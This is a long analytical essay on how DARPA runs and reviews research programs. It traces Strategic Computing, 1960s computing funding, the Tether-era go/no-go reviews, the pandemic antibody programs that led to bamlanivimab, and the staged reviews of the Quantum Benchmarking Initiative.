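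DARPA had planned to build six to eight general-purpose parallel computers as prototypes, test them on the same problems and continue with two or three. It also said that it might replace one application with another, for example the land vehicle with an underwater one. Conway's team said that the timelines were not a rigid schedule.

These provisions worked best where projects were alternatives to one another, so that DARPA could drop one without harming the rest. Most of Strategic Computing's projects depended on each other. The vehicle could not see the road without the vision work, and the vehicle was the main reason for the vision deadlines. A missed milestone was also hard to interpret, because researchers at every layer could reasonably blame the layer below. If the vehicle drove off the road, the vision method might be wrong, or it might be sound but need a faster computer.

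No one below DARPA's director was in charge of the whole chain. The program manager worked in the computing office, but other offices had much of the responsibility for microelectronics and the applications. In 1984, DARPA transferred the gallium arsenide work, originally a foundation of the microelectronics layer, to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program.

The people who had made the plan also left early. Cooper left in July 1985 and Kahn in September, less than two years after the plan appeared. Roland and Shiman list seven directors of DARPA, one of them acting, between 1983 and 1993. The computing office had five heads, one of them acting, in the eight years to 1991, and was reorganized twice. Their successors had less reason to defend the plan. They also had to learn how its layers were meant to fit together, and Kahn had kept much of that in his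 head. One program isn't enough to measure how much harm turnover does, but ARPA-E's records allow a better test.

The biggest correction came from one of these new heads, Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in November 1987. According to *Strategic Computing Initiative*, an unsigned online encyclopedia article, he thought DARPA should "surf" on promising technologies rather than "dog paddle", and he did not believe AI was the next wave. A different head might have judged the field as a whole differently.

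DARPA then moved toward what it called high-performance computing. It kept the stronger parts of the program, mainly the parallel computers, and replaced machine intelligence with "grand challenges" for computing. This was arguably good management, since the agency dropped what was failing and built on what worked. It also left DARPA, at the end of the ten years, pursuing a different goal from the one it had set in 1983.

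### What survived

Roland and Shiman concluded in 2002 that the program had remarkable technical successes but failed at its distinctive aim, connecting the layers. They also thought it was too soon for a final judgment.

The chip-making service, MOSIS, has a good claim to be one of the successes. It grew out of work by Conway and Carver Mead of Caltech, who had standardized the rules for designing chips so that a designer could send a design to a factory electronically. When Conway taught the method at MIT, her students had working chips of their own within weeks. Strategic Computing paid to extend this kind of service, but Kahn had already approved MOSIS in 1979, four years before the plan.

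The program has a stronger claim to credit for parallel computing. DARPA supported several designs, including the Connection Machine, which used thousands of simple processors. These computers suited scientific calculation better than the AI of the time, for a reason Kahn had given in May 1983. In a numerical problem, such as a weather forecast, a programmer can usually divide the work among the processors before the calculation starts. In a program that reasons with rules, each step often depends on the result of the previous one, so the work has to be divided as the program runs. Much of today's AI consists of neural networks, which are mostly arithmetic and divide up well. DARPA was right that machine intelligence would need parallel computers, but it planned to run the wrong kind of AI on them. The graphics chips that now run most neural networks also owe a great deal to the video game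 market, so it would be too generous to credit this program directly for them.

Some reviewers have judged the spending more harshly. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no money while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, and wonders what the program might have achieved if it had backed networks instead. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because the agency had funded the development of the internet protocols that the web runs on.

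### Whether anyone could have managed it

*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature and that the bottlenecks may have been insurmountable. If so, neither Kahn's approach nor Cooper's could have produced machine intelligence by 1993.

The later history of self-driving vehicles supports this view. In March 2004, DARPA offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself across a desert course of about 150 miles, and none got further than eight miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a course of 132 miles. The winner, from Stanford University, averaged about 30 kilometers per hour, half the top speed in the 1983 plan. It had satellite positioning and a detailed route supplied by DARPA, and its computers were far faster than anything Martin Marietta could have put in a vehicle in 1987.

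Bad timing only partly excuses the plan. DARPA's own figures showed in 1983 that the vehicle needed computers small enough to fit on board and at least 10,000 times faster than the affordable ones of the day. The agency could have made the vehicle's later deadlines conditional on such computers becoming available, and funded small vision experiments in the meantime. That would have kept it from promising Congress a robot scout, although it still would not have had one in 1993.

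## DARPA computing research with loose and with strict reviews

Kahn first proposed that Strategic Computing fund good researchers without saying what they would produce or when, much as ARPA had run computing research in the 1960s. Two of the agency's best-known results came out of that decade: time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2008, DARPA held go/no-go reviews of projects every 12 to 18 months, and leading computer scientists complained that the agency was abandoning the approach that had made it famous. If they were right, DARPA's record in computing is weak evidence for bounded programs.

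### Licklider's office and the ARPANET

Jack Ruina, who became ARPA's director in 1961, cared more about a project's scientific quality than its immediate military use. According to Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Ruina let office heads and program managers run their own research. They could fund proposals they had not asked for, award contracts without competition and promise money several years ahead.

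In 1962 Ruina hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run a new computing office. Licklider wanted people and computers to work as partners. He and his successors chose a few groups, many at universities such as MIT and Stanford, and supported them for years with few fixed targets.

Most computer users at the time handed their program to an operator and waited, often for hours, for a printout. A time-sharing computer worked on each user's program for a fraction of a second at a time, so each user seemed to have the machine to themselves. The research also had unplanned results. The House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S* (2005), the record of a hearing on Tether's changes, traces e-mail and instant messaging back to work on sharing computers in the 1960s.

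The ARPANET extended this sharing to computers in different cities, and it was much more tightly bounded than most of the office's work. ARPA wrote a specification for the network, and its contract with Bolt, Beranek and Newman called for four switching computers, the first of which was due in September 1969 and arrived on time. ARPA built its most famous product under a contract with a deadline, but many of the people who wanted the network and later made it useful belonged to groups that ARPA had funded for years without deadlines.

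Even the looser ARPA work had limits. Licklider's office had a budget and a military mission, which was to improve command and control. Its manager picked the groups and could decline to renew their funding. Milestones were the main thing it lacked. A group with little to show after three years had not missed a target, so the manager had to judge for himself whether to continue. That probably worked because the field was small and the managers knew it well.

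A way of funding research is also hard to judge by its most famous results. Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, warn that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures. Histories mostly leave out the 1960s groups that achieved little, so nobody can say what share of the projects Licklider funded succeeded.

### Heilmeier and the stealth aircraft

DARPA tightened its control of research long before Tether. During the Vietnam War, Congress used the Mansfield Amendment of 1970 to bar the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a military function. The rule did not last long, but Fuchs argues that it shortened the time horizons of government research for years afterwards. Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, gave every DARPA order a "wire brushing" to make sure it had concrete deliverables and milestones.

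DARPA's stealth aircraft program, Have Blue, took shape under Heilmeier, which counts against the view that strict targets kill good research. DARPA wanted an aircraft that was at least ten times harder to detect by radar, but most companies' first ideas offered only slight improvements. DARPA paid for small studies, and by the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. DARPA had not invited Lockheed at first, and Heilmeier let the company join without pay.

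Heilmeier agreed that the next step was a full-scale flight test but refused to go ahead without the Air Force's backing. The Air Force doubted that such an aircraft would be very useful. According to Cheney and Van Atta, it agreed to support the test only after being promised that the money would not come from its existing programs, especially the F-16 fighter. The prototype program ran from 1976 to 1978 and led to the F-117A, the first of a new generation of aircraft. This was a bounded program, with a measurable goal, small early studies and a likely user who had to commit before the expensive phase.

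Internet research also continued through these years. Kahn and Vinton Cerf devised TCP, the protocol that lets separate networks exchange data, in 1973, three years after the Mansfield Amendment, and DARPA kept funding the work during Heilmeier's term. Still, stealth suited his methods better than most computing research did, because an engineer can measure how strongly an aircraft reflects radar, while Licklider had no comparable measure of how well people and computers worked together.

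### Tether and the universities

In May 2005 the prominent computer scientists Edward Lazowska and David Patterson published an editorial in *Science* about DARPA under Tether. They wrote that its funding for information technology research at universities had dropped by nearly half in three years. They blamed secrecy, limits on the participation of foreign researchers, and the go/no-go reviews, which they thought discouraged academics from taking part.

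DARPA's own figures, which the House Committee on Science published that month, largely support their claims about funding. Between fiscal 2001 and 2004, the agency's spending on computer science rose from $546 million to $583 million, while the amount awarded directly to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39 percent of that spending to 21 percent.

Azoulay and colleagues say that academics' share of all DARPA funding fell by 50 percent, but the editorial and newspaper article they cite give figures only for computing. Tether told the committee that universities received about $450 million a year across all fields, plus $75 million in 2003 as subcontractors, and that the total had not fallen. His evidence for the trend was a graph of selected, unnamed universities. One had lost a great deal of funding, though its decline began before he arrived.

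DARPA also explained where the computing money had gone.

| Area | To universities, 2001 | To universities, 2004 | DARPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $67 million | $14 million | The work moved from research to building a supercomputer |
| Intelligent software | About $28 million | About $8 million | The tools moved into military applications |
| Information security | $20 million | $4 million | More of the work became secret |
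| Asymmetric threats, such as terrorism | $11 million to $12 million | None | Congress canceled the program |

These losses come to about $100 million, more than the total fall of $91 million, so universities must have gained a little elsewhere. None of DARPA's explanations involves a missed milestone. The reviews may well have put academics off, but the figures show only that DARPA had moved from studying things to building them and was keeping more of its work secret.

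DARPA could also move a project out of the universities because it had succeeded. Its program on networks of small sensors went so well that the agency wanted military versions, and it planned to make some of the work secret and bring in defense contractors. The *New York Times* reported that DARPA had cut or ended the research on as many as five campuses. Tether replied that universities had received $26.1 million from the program, more than the $18.8 million originally planned. Both accounts could be true, since DARPA reduced some university projects and enlarged others.

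Tether's broader defense was that DARPA had always existed to turn other people's basic research into something usable. He said that its own basic research budget had roughly tripled since 1999, to $170 million, and that his critics never named the research that was going undone. James Foley of the Computing Research Association called the latter claim "a shocking assertion" in CRA's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S., Part 1a* (2005), and pointed to ten underfunded areas that a presidential advisory committee had listed for cyber security alone. Kahn, who had wanted open-ended funding for Strategic Computing in 1982, nonetheless sided with Tether. He told the *Times* that "times have changed" and that DARPA was under pressure to be relevant.

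Some of the displaced researchers turned to the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of computer science. It received 6,500 computing proposals in 2004, up from 2,000 in 1999, and the share it could fund fell to 16 percent. The number of computer scientists was also growing, so DARPA was only partly responsible for the increase in proposals.

Fuchs takes a less gloomy view of the Tether years. For her study, published in 2010, she conducted more than fifty interviews and followed four semiconductor technologies that DARPA's microsystems office supported. Before 2001, managers brought leading academics together, gave them small amounts of money to pursue shared ideas and required them to compare results at workshops. Under Tether, managers did more to coordinate established companies with startups and universities, and held invitation-only workshops where competitors could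 share knowledge. She concludes that managers still steered technology by connecting people, though at a later stage of development. But her evidence comes from a hardware office, and the loudest complaints came from computer science.

DARPA also had famous results under Tether. It ran the desert races that helped start the modern self-driving car industry, and its research on software that learns from its user led to Apple's assistant Siri.

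### Why tolerance of early failure matters

The economist Gustavo Manso has modeled which rewards persuade someone to try a new method when an established one is available. In his model, the person needs protection from the consequences of early failure, or they will choose the established method. They also need a reward for long-run success, or they may not work hard at all. The funder does best by promising not to end the work after a poor start, even if it will later be tempted to. Prompt feedback also helps, because it keeps the person from spending too long on a bad idea.

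A simplified example with invented numbers shows why an early gate can discourage exploration. Suppose a researcher has five years of funding and an established method that produces a useful result in 80 percent of years. A new method has a 50 percent chance of working, and the researcher can find out whether it does by trying it for one year. It produces a useful result every year if it works and never produces one if it doesn't.

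- Without a gate, the established method yields an average of 4 results over the five years. Trying the new method yields 4.1, because the researcher can return to the old one for the remaining four years if the new one fails (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 × 0.8).
- With a gate that ends funding after a first year without a result, the established method yields 3.36 (0.8 × (1 + 4 × 0.8)). The new method yields only 2.5, because its failure now costs the researcher the other four years.

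The gate makes the old method a better choice than the new one, although it doesn't change how good either method is. This effect depends on what happens to a team that fails. If the manager lets the team switch methods and continue, the first calculation applies again.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested this idea by comparing Howard Hughes Medical Institute scientists, who can change direction, with NIH grantees, who have fixed aims. The institute appoints researchers for five years and usually renews them at least once. Its first review is fairly lenient, and researchers who are not renewed get two more years of funding. A standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and is harder to renew after a failure.

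The sample included 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995, and the researchers followed their work until 2006, according to a news article copied in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). The researchers compared how these scientists' output changed after appointment with how output changed among NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Hughes scientists before appointment.

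The Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment. Their research topics changed more, too. One would expect this combination if they were taking bigger risks, and it is harder to explain if the institute simply picked rising stars.

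The study still doesn't show how DARPA should run its reviews. The institute did not choose its scientists at random. Because it gave them money and prestige as well as freedom, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from each. The institute also reviewed its scientists and could drop them. The study is evidence against early, unforgiving reviews, but it offers little evidence on whether a funder should be able to stop the work.

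Scientists can sometimes take such risks under strict terms. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and its reviewers urged him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. It worked within four years, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the results. He said his funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed.

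### Where the ARPA model fits

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits only some kinds of research. It needs a clear practical mission with goals that managers can measure, which rules out fields such as high-energy physics. They describe a technology's progress as an S-shaped curve, with performance improving slowly at first, then quickly, and finally leveling off. The ARPA model works best near the start of the curve, when the technology exists but few people have explored it.

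Their last condition is that private companies have trouble taking an invention to market. A new way of storing energy needs a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers as soon as it goes on sale, but a startup with a promising drug can often sell it to a larger company partway through clinical trials. By this test, the ARPA model has less to add in drug development, which is part of ARPA-H's work, than in energy.

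Computing in the 1960s was a young technology, and ARPA had a practical reason to fund it, but much of Licklider's program would have struggled to meet the requirement for measurable goals. His approach and the stricter one may suit different stages of the same field. Loose funding helped to create time-sharing and a community of researchers who wanted to connect their computers, and by 1968 ARPA understood their needs well enough to write a specification for the network. It would also be unfair to compare Licklider's results directly with Tether's, because Tether was funding a much more mature science.

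A demanding target can move exploration from researchers to the program manager, a shift that Azoulay and colleagues say happens under the ARPA model. In the example above, the gate favored the established method because that method usually produced an acceptable result. If the manager sets a target that the established method can't reach, as ARPA-E did with its $100 storage target, a team can no longer pass the gate by using that method. The manager can fund several new methods and keep the ones that work, even though each team faces a strict review. But a discovery outside the target, such as e-mail, is less likely to get the time it needs.

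The managers' incentives fit Manso's model only in part. Azoulay and colleagues note that a program's outcome does not necessarily affect a manager's next job, so managers can risk failure. But they usually leave within five years, often long before anyone can tell whether a program mattered, so their main reward for lasting success is a good reputation among researchers.

The argument also depends on managers being free to choose their own problems. Cheney and Van Atta write that the director influenced new programs more in the Tether years than in most other periods. That may have narrowed DARPA's search for ideas more than the go/no-go reviews did, because about a hundred managers choosing for themselves will probably try a wider range of problems than one director.

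## DARPA's pandemic programs: one large aim passed through several short programs

Any DARPA aim that takes longer than a manager's short term has to pass between managers. The agency pursued pandemic prevention through at least three programs between 2011 and 2020. Matt Hepburn, an Army physician, launched the best known of them, the Pandemic Prevention Platform (P3). In DARPA's *Removing the Viral Threat* (2017), he said success could "take viral infectious disease outbreaks off the table" as a threat to American troops and a cause of global instability.

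P3 had the narrower goal of getting from a new virus to a protective treatment in 60 days. COVID-19 arrived about halfway through the program. P3's teams found antibodies that went into treatments, but the work took months longer than 60 days and relied on the slow manufacturing that Hepburn had wanted to replace.

### ADEPT and the award to Moderna

P3 grew out of ADEPT (Autonomous Diagnostics to Enable Prevention and Therapeutics), which Dan Wattendorf managed. Nextgov's *DARPA's Pandemic Prevention Platform* (2021) lists him and Hepburn among the people behind DARPA's later work on COVID-19.

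ADEPT began as part of DARPA's synthetic biology research and covered a wide range of topics. Most of the first tasks in DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) concern diagnostic tests and genetic circuits that would sit inside a cell, detect a change in a person's health and respond to it. DARPA's slides, *Autonomous Diagnostics to Enable Prevention and Treatment (ADEPT)*, add projects on altitude sickness, blood loss and growing red blood cells in the laboratory.

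The part of ADEPT that mattered most for pandemics used genetic instructions as medicine. Its researchers wanted to inject people with DNA or with messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that cells read to make a protein. If the instructions are for a piece of the virus, the injection is a vaccine, and the body takes weeks to build a lasting defense. The instructions can also be for an antibody, a protein that the immune system makes to attach to a particular virus and block it. The body can then start making the antibody within hours or days, but the protection fades after weeks or months.

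ADEPT's work on finished antibodies was called PROTECT. DARPA told the PROTECT teams that "the minimum is not the goal" and that the program would probably change as they made progress. DARPA would judge them on several competing goals, including fast protection, usefulness against the diseases that worried the government most, and a plausible commercial product. Their contracts had a base period followed by optional periods, so DARPA could stop a team by declining the next option. These terms gave the manager a lot of room for judgment, but they make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a team passed.

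One of the teams was Moderna, then a young private company. DARPA gave it $0.7 million for a seedling study in March 2013 and up to $24.6 million that October, over as long as five years, as Moderna (2013) announced. The award was for mRNA drugs that produce antibodies, which Moderna contrasted with vaccines. People often describe it as an award for a vaccine, as the Congressional Research Service's *DARPA's Pandemic-Related Programs* (2020) does. Nextgov even credits four P3 teams with developing a COVID-19 vaccine, though those teams, too, worked on antibodies. The award may still have helped with Moderna's vaccine, because both kinds of product depend on getting fragile mRNA into cells intact.

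DARPA's budget documents list about $189 million for ADEPT's basic research from fiscal 2012 to 2017, including planned amounts for some years. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) lists about $80 million more for 2014 to 2016 under what appears to be the program's applied research line. Moderna's award was therefore less than a tenth of the combined total.

DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) set two demanding goals for ADEPT's final year: to identify antibodies from patients in under 30 days, and to show in a clinical trial that gene-encoded antibodies, which had already protected animals, work in people. Researchers probably missed the second goal, because DARPA's plans for fiscal 2020 still included starting a safety trial of such an antibody, which normally comes before a trial of whether a treatment works. DARPA still ended ADEPT in 2017, apart from $2.5 million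 in funding the following year, and continued the antibody work under P3.

### P3 and its 60 days

A P3 team would start with blood from someone who had recovered from the disease. It would find the antibodies that attached to the virus, test which ones stopped it from infecting cells, and improve the best through rapid rounds of artificial evolution. It would then encode the best resulting antibody in DNA or RNA so that the patient's own muscle cells could make it. This would avoid the usual step of companies making antibodies in bioreactors, which are large tanks of living cells.

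Hepburn thought three pieces were missing: a quick way to grow virus for the tests, a quick way to improve antibodies outside the body, and an efficient way to deliver the instructions. In February 2018, DARPA (2018) named four organizations to do the work: Duke University, Vanderbilt University, the Canadian company AbCellera and AstraZeneca's MedImmune. Duke's award was $12.8 million over 30 months, according to Infection Control Today's *Duke Institute Tapped to Build a Rapid-Response System for Viral Pandemics*. The program had about $67 million for fiscal 2018 to 2020, including $24.5 million that was only planned when DARPA published its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019).

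P3 required each team to run its whole process in five simulated outbreaks over four years, at first with viruses the team chose and later with viruses DARPA chose. In two of the simulations, the team would learn which virus it faced only when the 60-day clock started, so it could not prepare for that virus in advance. The speech teams of the 1970s, by contrast, could prepare for their test by restricting the grammar. Each P3 team also had to complete a safety trial in people.

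DARPA's descriptions of what the 60 days covered varied. In 2017 Hepburn described the limit as the time from identifying a virus to getting a treatment to health workers. A year later, DARPA counted from when the team received a sample of the virus. The 60-day demonstration in the 2019 budget document ended with protecting animals, so a team could have passed it without making any doses for people.

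### What the teams delivered in 2020

By the start of 2020, P3's teams had shown that they could find and manufacture antibodies in under 90 days, using influenza, Zika and the coronavirus MERS, according to DARPA's *COVID-19* (2020). That was roughly the interim target for fiscal 2019. Amy Jenkins had by then taken over P3 from Hepburn. She recalls in Upworthy Science's *Inside Scoop* that when she visited the teams early that year, they wondered whether they should be doing something about the new virus.

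The DARPA-funded teams switched to Covid-19 in 2020. AbCellera received a blood sample at the end of February and, working with a vaccine center at the National Institutes of Health, identified more than 1,000 candidate antibodies. The drug company Eli Lilly helped choose one to develop, and human trials began in June. The Food and Drug Administration authorized emergency use of the antibody, bamlanivimab, on November 9. Vanderbilt discovered the antibodies used in a second treatment and licensed them to AstraZeneca.

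| Step | P3's target | Result with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a potent antibody | Under 20 days, in a test planned for fiscal 2020 | Under 90 days for all four teams |
| Have a treatment ready | 60 days | About 150 days until AstraZeneca's first safety trial; just over eight months from AbCellera's blood sample to its emergency authorization |
| Have the patient's body make the antibody | Protection within three days of the dose | Neither treatment worked this way; Duke was still preparing its mRNA version for clinical studies in March 2021 |

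The 150-day figure comes from a September 2020 radio report, *Coronavirus Challenges Pandemic Preparedness Program* (Palca, 2020). Jenkins told Palca that missing the 60-day target was acceptable because the program had not finished and the process would have taken many years five years earlier. This defense is reasonable, since DARPA had set the target for the end of the program. Eight months is also a harsh comparison because it includes clinical trials, which take time however quickly a team finds its antibody.

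The missing delivery method is harder to excuse. Jesse Erasmus of the University of Washington told Palca that RNA-delivered antibodies were "not ready for prime time", because a patient needed more RNA than a doctor could inject into an arm muscle. Delivery was one of the three problems Hepburn had set out to solve, and P3 was supposed to save time mainly by solving it.

DARPA announced P3's success before the program's final test. In DARPA (2020), the agency's director, Victoria Coleman, cited P3 as an example of transformational change when, by the agency's own count, it was two years into a four-year program. In January 2021 the developers of the treatment, bamlanivimab, reported that it cut the risk of symptomatic COVID-19 by up to 80 percent among residents and staff of care homes. But in April the Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission to use it on its own, because new variants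 resisted it. A system that could reliably produce a replacement in 60 days would have been especially useful then.

Even a perfect P3 might not have prevented the pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic 60 days later. AbCellera didn't get its blood sample until the end of February, so a 60-day process starting from that sample would have finished in late April. P3 aimed to speed up the work after a sample arrived, but it had no control over when that happened. The program's target was therefore sensible for a laboratory but a poor substitute for Hepburn's larger ambition.

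All four teams were still in the program in November 2020. Duke's 30-month award was shorter than the program, so DARPA presumably had to decide whether to keep funding Duke after it ended. The teams may all have done well at such reviews, or DARPA may have been lenient. Its announcements do not include the milestone results needed to tell which.

### How the aim outlasted its managers

William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta, who study DARPA, call a sequence like this one "multigenerational programs". Windham (2019) explains in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* that DARPA can start a follow-on program if the results are promising, or end or redirect the work if they are poor or point elsewhere. DARPA therefore doesn't have to promise ten years of funding at the start.

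According to DARPA (2016), new managers feel no loyalty to the ideas or performers they inherit and are free to change or cut them. For P3, Hepburn kept ADEPT's work on antibodies but not most of its other projects. P3 was also much smaller, receiving about $25 million in its largest year, while ADEPT seems to have received about $76 million in fiscal 2015.

In October 2020 DARPA moved on to manufacturing with Nucleic Acids On-Demand World-Wide, or NOW. It committed up to $56 million for Moderna to develop a mobile unit for making vaccines and treatments. This was more than twice Moderna's 2013 award, and the company said the new agreement built on that earlier work. ADEPT had supported the basic technology, P3 tried to find the right antibody quickly, and NOW was meant to make the product close to where people needed it.

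DARPA also created a permanent office for this research, the Biological Technologies Office, in 2014. An office can keep recruiting managers interested in the work after the people who began it have left. The Congressional Research Service cites a finding by government auditors that DARPA's results are more likely to reach users when the agency has had a sustained interest in the area. That suggests the sequence of programs matters as well as the individual programs. Hepburn said in 2016 that handing a technology to users could take five or ten years. Moderna's vaccine was authorized in December 2020, almost eight years after the seedling study and long after Wattendorf's program had ended.

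Other agencies have also pursued this aim. JPEO-CBRND, the Defense Department office that acquires defenses against biological weapons, sought its own system for finding potent antibodies "in days". An advisory board to the health secretary recommended a target of 28 days for responding to an unknown disease. Vanderbilt has since joined a vaccine program at ARPA-H. DARPA's own commitment is less certain. Its biology office says the purpose of its 2026 general call for proposals is to protect the nation's warfighters, which could include pandemic research but does not require it. An aim that continues only if each new manager finds it worthwhile can end without anyone canceling it.

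### How much difference DARPA made

DARPA supplied a small share of the funding for mRNA. By November 2013 Moderna had secured more than $415 million in financing and partnerships (Moderna, 2013). DARPA's two awards that year came to at most $25.3 million, about 6 percent of that amount. Moderna had secured more than $300 million of the total before the financing round it closed that month, so it already had other funders when DARPA made its October award.

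Others soon funded similar work. In 2015 the drug company Merck agreed to a $100 million deal with Moderna for antiviral vaccines and treatments that give immediate immunity, according to *Merck & Co. Jumps Into RNA Frenzy With $100 Million Bet* (Vermes, 2015). The Gates Foundation followed in 2016 with up to $20 million for mRNA-encoded antibodies against HIV, a project very similar to PROTECT (Moderna, 2016).

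Early public money can matter more than its size suggests if it persuades others to invest. Hepburn described part of the job as reducing a technology's risk until private companies would pay to develop it. James Crowe, who led Vanderbilt's work, compared DARPA's role to the first four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched. Crowe was not a neutral judge, because he had received DARPA money. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, pointed instead to rapid progress across medicine, though his own institute had helped to develop both bamlanivimab and Moderna's vaccine.

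Companies outside DARPA's programs give a rough idea of what would have happened in 2020 without them. Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, neither of which appears in DARPA's account of its pandemic work, won American authorization for an mRNA vaccine a week before Moderna. Regeneron, which was not a P3 performer, began testing its own antibody treatment in people in June 2020, the same month as Lilly, and received authorization 12 days after Lilly did. Without DARPA, the United States would probably have had an mRNA vaccine and an antibody treatment at about the same time, but it would have had fewer suppliers, which matters a great deal when doses are scarce. DARPA deserves more credit for Lilly's antibody, bamlanivimab, than for Moderna's vaccine, because P3 directly funded the work that found the antibody.

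Any estimate of the return on this research should also include the work that didn't produce what was planned. By fiscal 2016, ADEPT's listed basic research results no longer included the genetic circuits that had featured heavily in its first plans. A related program began in 2017 with $13 million for interfering particles, stripped-down versions of a virus that would spread alongside it and compete with it. Four years later, one of the groups DARPA funded was still developing them. The ECHO program aimed to diagnose infections from changes in the patient's own cells, but its team's first authorized COVID-19 test detected the virus in saliva.

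## Recent DARPA decisions to continue or stop: quantum computers, a seaplane, a nuclear rocket and a spaceplane

DARPA published little about how its pandemic teams did at their reviews. It has published much more about the reviews that companies must pass to advance in its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI), which began in July 2024 to determine whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. In October 2026, DARPA moved four more companies into the last stage, where each can receive up to $300 million. Since 2020, three other programs, for a spaceplane, a nuclear rocket and a giant seaplane, have ended before anything flew. DARPA did not say that any team in those three programs had missed a target.

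### What DARPA wants to know about quantum computers

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of the two. For some problems, such as simulating molecules, a quantum computer should need far fewer steps. But qubits are easily disturbed, so a long calculation needs a fault-tolerant machine, which spreads each piece of information over many qubits and corrects errors as it runs.

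DARPA counts a quantum computer as useful, or "utility-scale", if the value of its computing exceeds its cost. According to the applicant Q&A issued with DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), the agency will generally measure that value in dollars and expects each company to explain how it would calculate the figure for its own machine.

A measure in dollars works for every design, whereas a count of qubits would not, because some kinds of qubit make far more errors than others. It also avoids a flaw in the 1971 speech target, which a team could make easier by restricting the grammar. A quantum computer that handles only easy problems isn't worth much, because an ordinary computer can already solve them. However, a company has an obvious interest in a generous estimate of what its machine's answers would be worth.

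DARPA is unsure about both sides of the comparison. *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), the call for new entrants, says that for most proposed uses nobody has rigorously compared a quantum computer with the best conventional methods. It also says that many scientists and engineers expect a useful quantum computer based on conventional designs to be decades away. QBI is meant to detect an approach that would produce one much sooner.

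### Three stages and the money attached to them

| Stage | What the company has to show | Expected length | Most it can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A plausible design for a complete, useful machine | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | A research plan that could produce the machine, with its risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | About 12 months | $15 million |
| C | Evidence, including tests of hardware, that the machine can be built as designed and will work as intended | About 36 months, depending on the company | $300 million |

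Each stage of the review is more demanding and more expensive than the last, so DARPA can look at many companies cheaply and spend heavily on only a few. A company that stops after Stage A has cost DARPA at most 1/300 of the maximum a company can receive in Stage C.

In Stage A, a company can receive up to $150,000 after the kickoff meeting, $500,000 after a design review in the fourth month and $350,000 for its final report in the sixth. The listed requirement for each payment is a report. A company can meet every milestone, collect the full $1 million and still not advance, because moving to the next stage is "at the government's discretion". DARPA names the subjects it will examine but publishes no score that would guarantee advancement.

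DARPA also limits its share of the costs. Of the $15 million available in Stage B, up to $5 million is for tasks common to all the companies. The rest is for Stage C preparation and can't exceed a third of what the company spends each year on developing its machine. In Stage C, DARPA can pay no more than half of a company's development costs in any year. To receive the full $300 million over three years, a company would have to spend an average of at least $200 million a year.

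This rule keeps DARPA from becoming the only funder of a design that no investor believes in. It also gives investors and company boards some influence over how long the work lasts, because if a company cuts its own spending, the maximum DARPA can pay it also falls.

### Independent testers

In QBI, a government team checks the companies' work with help from outside laboratories, a process called independent verification and validation. The speech teams of the 1970s, by contrast, reported results on tasks they had largely chosen themselves. In Stage A, the government team reviews a company's draft design and then explains the design back to the company as it understands it, which should expose misunderstandings before anyone makes a decision. In Stage C, it tests components, subsystems and algorithms. Joe Altepeter, the program manager, promised in DARPA (2025) that the team would do all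 this "without slowing the companies down".

An organization that DARPA pays to test quantum computers may not be eligible for an award to build them, and DARPA can require it to declare its role when it applies for other government work on them. Testers must also sign agreements on conflicts of interest and data protection. DARPA handles conflicts case by case.

One contract shows how hard it is to keep testers separate from the industry in a small field. University of Maryland's *UMD ARLIS Researchers Awarded $34.8M Research Contract* (2026) announced that one of the university's laboratories would run independent tests for QBI over four and a half years. Under the same contract, the laboratory will work with an unnamed "leading quantum technology company" to find new uses for quantum computers. IonQ, one of the companies in QBI, has its headquarters in College Park, where the university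 is. The laboratory will have some interest in the technology's success, although none of this shows that the tests will be biased. Few people without ties to the industry would know how to run them.

DARPA judges each proposal against its published criteria, so the companies are not supposed to be competing with one another. It sets no limit on how many companies may pursue the same kind of qubit, and all of them could pass, or none. In most DARPA programs an adequate team can lose out to a better one, but in QBI this can happen only if DARPA runs short of money, because the agency promises to evaluate viable approaches only as far as funding allows.

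### Which companies advanced

By April 2025, DARPA had chosen 18 companies for Stage A after reading their abstracts and hearing a day of presentations from each. It eventually named 16 of them. Google joined that September. On November 6, 2025, 11 of the 16 went on to Stage B, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025).

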